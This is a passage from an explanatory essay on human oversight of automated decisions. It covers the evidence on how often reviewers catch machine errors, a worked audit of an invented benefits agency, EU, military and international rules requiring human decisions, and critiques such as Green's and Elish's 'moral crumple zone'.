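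Asking people to explain an override is a milder obstacle. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), people who had to request and explain each change to a statistical forecast made fewer harmful changes but still made useful ones. The explanation has to be quick to give, or it will deter correct overrides too. A second person's approval takes more time, and it adds little if that person relies on the first person's account.

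Restricting overrides to people with a good record should raise *h* and lower *f* if the differences between people last, as they did among the bail judges. But someone who was right in 12 of 20 overrides could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a record that short isn't enough to tell an expert from someone whose overrides do more harm than good.

### Adding more people

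A second reviewer should raise *h*. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, together they will catch 91%. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) explained why such redundancy can fail. Many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, but Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes Sagan's three mechanisms by which redundancy can make a system less reliable. An extra part can bring down the whole system, as when an added guard is an insider who helps the attackers (*common-mode error*). People may take less care because they expect others to do the job (*social shirking*). An organisation that feels safer may take more risks (*overcompensation*). Backups can also hide faults, because people may not notice that one part has failed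 while the system keeps working.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the fault, but one failure is not enough to show this.

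Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, that how much shirking matters depends on how strong it is. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

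| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every version of the model, and a large team becomes useless only in the harshest version. Bunn also notes that a larger force can require two people for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one insider to cause a disaster. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation found that insiders could make the policy backfire and that shirking made this worse, while overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. But those results depend on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions about the strengths of these effects, which nobody had measured.

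In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) measured shirking in inspection work by having 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them worked after a robot that had marked nearly every defect but missed five near the end. Those students found an average of 3.3 of the five, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, so the students who followed the robot had probably looked at the defects without paying attention, which a log of where they looked would not have shown.

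*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared individuals with pairs who inspected the same images one after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching and raised fewer false alarms than first inspectors. These pairs still found more targets than individuals, so a second inspector can help even when they put in less effort.

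Two people who look at the same evidence also tend to miss the same things. In Danish breast screening, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that the first reader found 63.7% of cancers and double reading found 73.9%. If two readers of that ability missed cancers independently of each other, they would have flagged about 87% between them. Consensus decisions that wrongly cleared some women may explain part of the gap. Double reading took roughly twice the work to gain ten percentage points, whereas the AI-supported group in MASAI did better than double reading with little more than one reading per woman.

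### A worked audit

Effects measured in one workplace may not carry over to another, so an organisation needs to test its own arrangement. Gaube and colleagues call this level of oversight "systemic", meaning that someone watches results across many cases and changes the system instead of correcting one output at a time. The following example is invented.

A benefits agency uses software to decide 100,000 claims a year, and caseworkers check every decision before it takes effect. The agency logs each software decision, the software's confidence, and what the caseworker saw and did. Auditors draw 2,000 decisions at random, including ones that nobody overrode. Experts work out the right answer for each without seeing what the software or the caseworker decided.

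The software was wrong in 40 of the 2,000 cases, so *e* is 2%. Caseworkers corrected 18 of those 40 errors, so *h* is 45%. They also rejected 39 of the 1,960 right decisions, so *f* is about 2%. The h/f ratio is about 23, but at this error rate it would have to exceed 49 for overrides to reduce errors. The caseworkers' overrides raised the number of errors from 40 to 61.

With only 40 errors, the true *h* could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The agency therefore plants 400 wrong decisions among the real ones over several months, with a safeguard that stops any that caseworkers accept from reaching a claimant. Caseworkers catch 188 of the 400, or 47%, which narrows the range to 42–52% for errors like the planted ones.

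The auditors also divide the sample by the software's confidence. The 200 cases with the lowest confidence, a tenth of the sample, contain 28 of the 40 errors. In those cases, caseworkers corrected 15 errors and rejected only six correct decisions. In the other 1,800 cases, they corrected three errors and rejected 33 correct decisions. The agency can now compare three options, counting the harm of one wrong override as 1.

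| Option | Wrong decisions accepted | Right decisions rejected | Total harm if both errors are equally bad | If accepting a wrong decision is 5 times as bad | If it is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the check | 40 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Check every decision | 22 | 39 | 61 | 149 | 1,139 |
| Check the least confident tenth | 25 | 6 | 31 | 131 | 1,256 |

Checking only the tenth of decisions in which the system is least confident is best unless accepting a wrong decision is more than 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Above that ratio, checking every decision does less harm, though it takes ten times the staff time. The agency could use that time to give claimants a quick appeal, which might catch more errors than the check does.

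When the stakes are high, the choice depends on only three errors that caseworkers caught among the confident decisions. Before permanently changing the system, the agency should randomly assign claims to the two kinds of checking for a few months and audit both groups in the same way. It should repeat the audit after any major software update, because *e* will have changed and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

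### When failures are rare

Estimating *h* requires wrong outputs, and good machines produce few. If auditors find *m* wrong outputs, the margin of error on *h* is roughly

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/m).

When *h* is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong outputs. To find that many, experts would have to check about 4,800 random outputs at an error rate of 2%, 96,000 at one error in 1,000, and nearly ten million at one in 100,000. In MASAI, which had 53,043 women in the AI group and two years of follow-up, the estimate of sensitivity still ranged from 76.4% to 84.2%.

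Auditors can reduce their work by sampling more heavily where they expect errors and giving those cases less weight in the totals. This fails if the machine assigns high confidence to wrong answers in cases that auditors rarely check.

Planting errors is a quick way to measure how many people catch, but it can overestimate their usual performance. The airport screener in the earlier example catches 70% of threats while planted images keep the share of threats at 5%, but only 49% once the planting stops. An organisation that plants errors for a month and then relies on the result will therefore overestimate *h*. If it keeps planting them, it gets the higher catch rate and a fair measure of it. Planted errors are also limited to the kinds their designers thought of. Someone who catches all 100 planted errors could still miss 3% of errors of the same kind, and the result is little evidence about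 other kinds.

Mock attacks on nuclear sites have a similar limitation. Bunn explains that guards fight the mock attackers with equipment like laser tag gear, and they know when the test is happening. Such tests still expose weaknesses that the site can fix, but they cannot show whether a guard would be alert on an ordinary night.

An organisation that cannot measure *h* can still work out how high it must be for overrides to reduce harm. When failures are very rare, nearly every override is wrong, so the override rate is a good estimate of *f*. Suppose people override one output in 1,000 and the machine is wrong in one case in 100,000. If accepting a wrong output is 10,000 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the check reduces harm as long as people catch more than 1% of the errors. If it is only 100 times as harmful, people would have to catch every error for the check to avoid increasing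 harm.

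## Laws and commitments that require a human decision

The law may require an organisation to keep a human check even if the organisation finds that the check adds more errors than it removes. The main rules describe what a person must be able to do, such as understand a system or stop it, but none sets a minimum rate for catching errors or a maximum rate of wrong overrides.

### High-risk AI in Europe

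The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rule, which covers AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

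These provisions deal with the overseer's knowledge and power, two of the four things Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. They do less about dull work or performance targets that keep the overseer from using that knowledge or power.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the machine. Awareness alone is a modest safeguard, since a warning in Skitka's experiment did not help students notice failures that the machine missed. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of overriding a correct output.

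Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's preamble as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Suppose each checker confirms 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lets through 9% of false matches but also rejects 19% of true ones. That is a reasonable trade when a false match could get an innocent person arrested. But both checkers compare the same two pictures, so a close lookalike may fool them both.

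EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match can do some of its worst harm in those settings.

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out how often people press it when they should.

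As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The EU delayed it partly so that companies would have technical standards before the duties begin.

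### When the human step is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a specific law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

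Because the right covers only decisions made solely by a machine, an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators said in 2018 guidance that a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved a lender that had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every loan application from people with low scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted, applicants would lose their protection, because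 the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam had reached a similar conclusion about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The SCHUFA test is practical because a court can find out how often lenders follow a score without knowing which scores were wrong. But that rate can mislead, because a loan officer who overrides scores at random will seem more independent than one who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score.

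### Human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a person to approve every target, so an operator can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing when, where and against what to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

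Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. The article gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers a drone that hunts for single tanks nearby.

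The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this senior approval if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery defending a base. The officials' review is therefore optional in some cases where the operator has the least time to judge, although the ordinary testing requirements still apply.

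The 2023 version may be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. None had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which summarises a Washington Post report.

Other military guidance was already changing. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The person's role would shift from approving actions to vetoing them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

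The Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a bill that would write the directive's standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what the required human judgment would involve.

A draft text at UN talks in Geneva included a more definite rule, requiring a person to verify any target chosen by AI before a strike. American and Russian delegates got that provision deleted, along with a requirement that such weapons operate predictably and reliably, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. RTVI reports that they did so on 4 September 2026, the last day of the session. The text is only advisory, though it could lead to a treaty. The deleted verification rule would not have guaranteed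 good judgment. In 2003, a Patriot crew approved the attack on the British Tornado after about a minute with a misleading screen.

### From nuclear weapons to all AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and includes no means of checking that either country complies.

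The commitment also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings leaders would base it on. In the Soviet Union in 1983, people controlled the launch decision, as the commitment requires, but a computer gave a false warning of incoming missiles. A commitment that addressed false warnings would also have to cover how officers check a warning and what independent evidence they check it against.

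American policy has since become less explicit in public. Guidance that accompanied a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex. The ban may survive there or in other policies. The Senate bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

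On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a much broader commitment in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, urging countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His immediate concern is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first of four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

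That guardrail assumes people can notice and correct the faults of very capable systems. Burnham told MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute thinks AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). If the institute is right, a promise to keep control will mean little unless countries are also willing to delay systems that nobody can oversee. Agreement may also be hard to reach, because President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

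### Green's criticism

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that staff remain free to override the algorithm, and some required that human involvement be "meaningful". Green concluded that all three kinds are flawed because they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

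Green also argues that such policies can do harm even when staff follow them. A promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing, although its workings were a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with it. That freedom protects defendants only if judges use it well, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not.

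Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's claim is too strong as a general claim about people. Workers on the Allegheny County hotline often caught scores that were too low, and radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial dismissed hundreds of AI flags, mostly correctly. These successes still support adopting Green's proposal, because they demonstrate that evidence can show which oversight works.

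The proposal has drawbacks. Tests before adoption have to use old or planted cases, and the next software update can make the results out of date. A long approval process also keeps staff working without an algorithm, and nobody may have tested whether they do any better that way. An agency could reduce both problems by starting with a small randomised trial and making wider use depend on the results. Public approval would be much harder to arrange for weapons, whose performance governments keep secret.

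### Reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of human decisions can accept all of Green's evidence and still want a person to decide, on the view that a human decision can be worth some extra errors. Nobody chooses voters or jurors only for their accuracy, and many people would object to a machine convicting defendants, even if it made fewer mistakes than a jury.

One reason to require a human decision is accountability. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ray Ramos, a US Army Ranger platoon leader, authorised soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The soldiers fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling a commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, and argues that people should keep making such decisions. The story is poor evidence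 that people choose targets more accurately than machines, and Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. But the commander knew who had made the decision, and that person could explain it, learn from it and be punished for it.

A second reason is dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and are not mortal, so they should not have the power of life and death over people. In less drastic decisions, someone who loses a job or custody of a child because of a score may similarly feel that nobody considered them as a person, even if the score was right.

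People also need to be able to contest a decision. A benefits claimant may have a good argument that fits none of the boxes on the form. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people explain their side to a human who can change the outcome.

The last reason to require a human decision is that people may hold back from killing even when the law permits it. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, another former Ranger, describes a young girl in Afghanistan who walked round his team's position with some goats while scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks the laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them suggested it. A machine that classified her as a lawful target would have been right in the narrow sense, and a soldier's refusal to fire would have counted as a false override, even though that refusal is what makes the human decision valuable in this case.

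These reasons do not justify every kind of human step, because each requires the person to have particular abilities.

| Reason | What the person must be able to do | A human step that fails to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Prevent the outcome and explain the choice | Approving outputs too fast to read them |
| Dignity | Consider the individual's circumstances | Signing a letter that reports a score |
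| Contestability | Hear the objection and reverse the decision | A reviewer who sees only the score |
| Restraint in killing | See the target and refuse to fire | Releasing a swarm that picks its targets later |

The loss of accuracy from requiring human review also depends on how the review is arranged. In the hypothetical benefits agency, checking every decision would add about 1,050 errors a year, which is a lot to accept for the sake of contestability. An appeal to a person with real authority would serve claimants better, because staff would review the cases in which someone has a reason to object.

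### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a weakness in the argument from accountability. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447. In the passage quoted by The Straits Times, Elish notes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

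Blame can fall unevenly, as it did after the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although its software and staffing choices had made the car's safety depend on one person's attention. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame for watching a phone, but Uber had created a job in which such a lapse was likely.

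A rule that requires a human decision can produce more cases like this. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted software changes, according to The Straits Times. If AI produces changes faster than senior engineers can read them, a signature no longer shows that anyone judged the code, though it still identifies someone to blame.

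The false appearance of accountability can also make systems less safe. A company that can blame the overseer has less reason to fix its software or hire more staff. Overseers who expect to be blamed for overriding the machine may do so less often, even when they have good evidence. Albright explains some bail judges' decisions this way.

Elish's argument is compatible with human accountability, but it limits who can fairly be held accountable. Overseers should answer for errors that they had the evidence, power and time to prevent. Responsibility for other errors should go to the people who designed the system, decided to use it or set the overseer's workload. The AI Act partly does this by fining the organisations that supply and use high-risk systems, not the employee who oversees them. But an employer can still dismiss that employee, and prosecutors can bring charges under other laws.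 To apportion blame fairly after a failure, investigators would need a record of how many cases the overseer had to check, how much time was available for each and what the screen showed.
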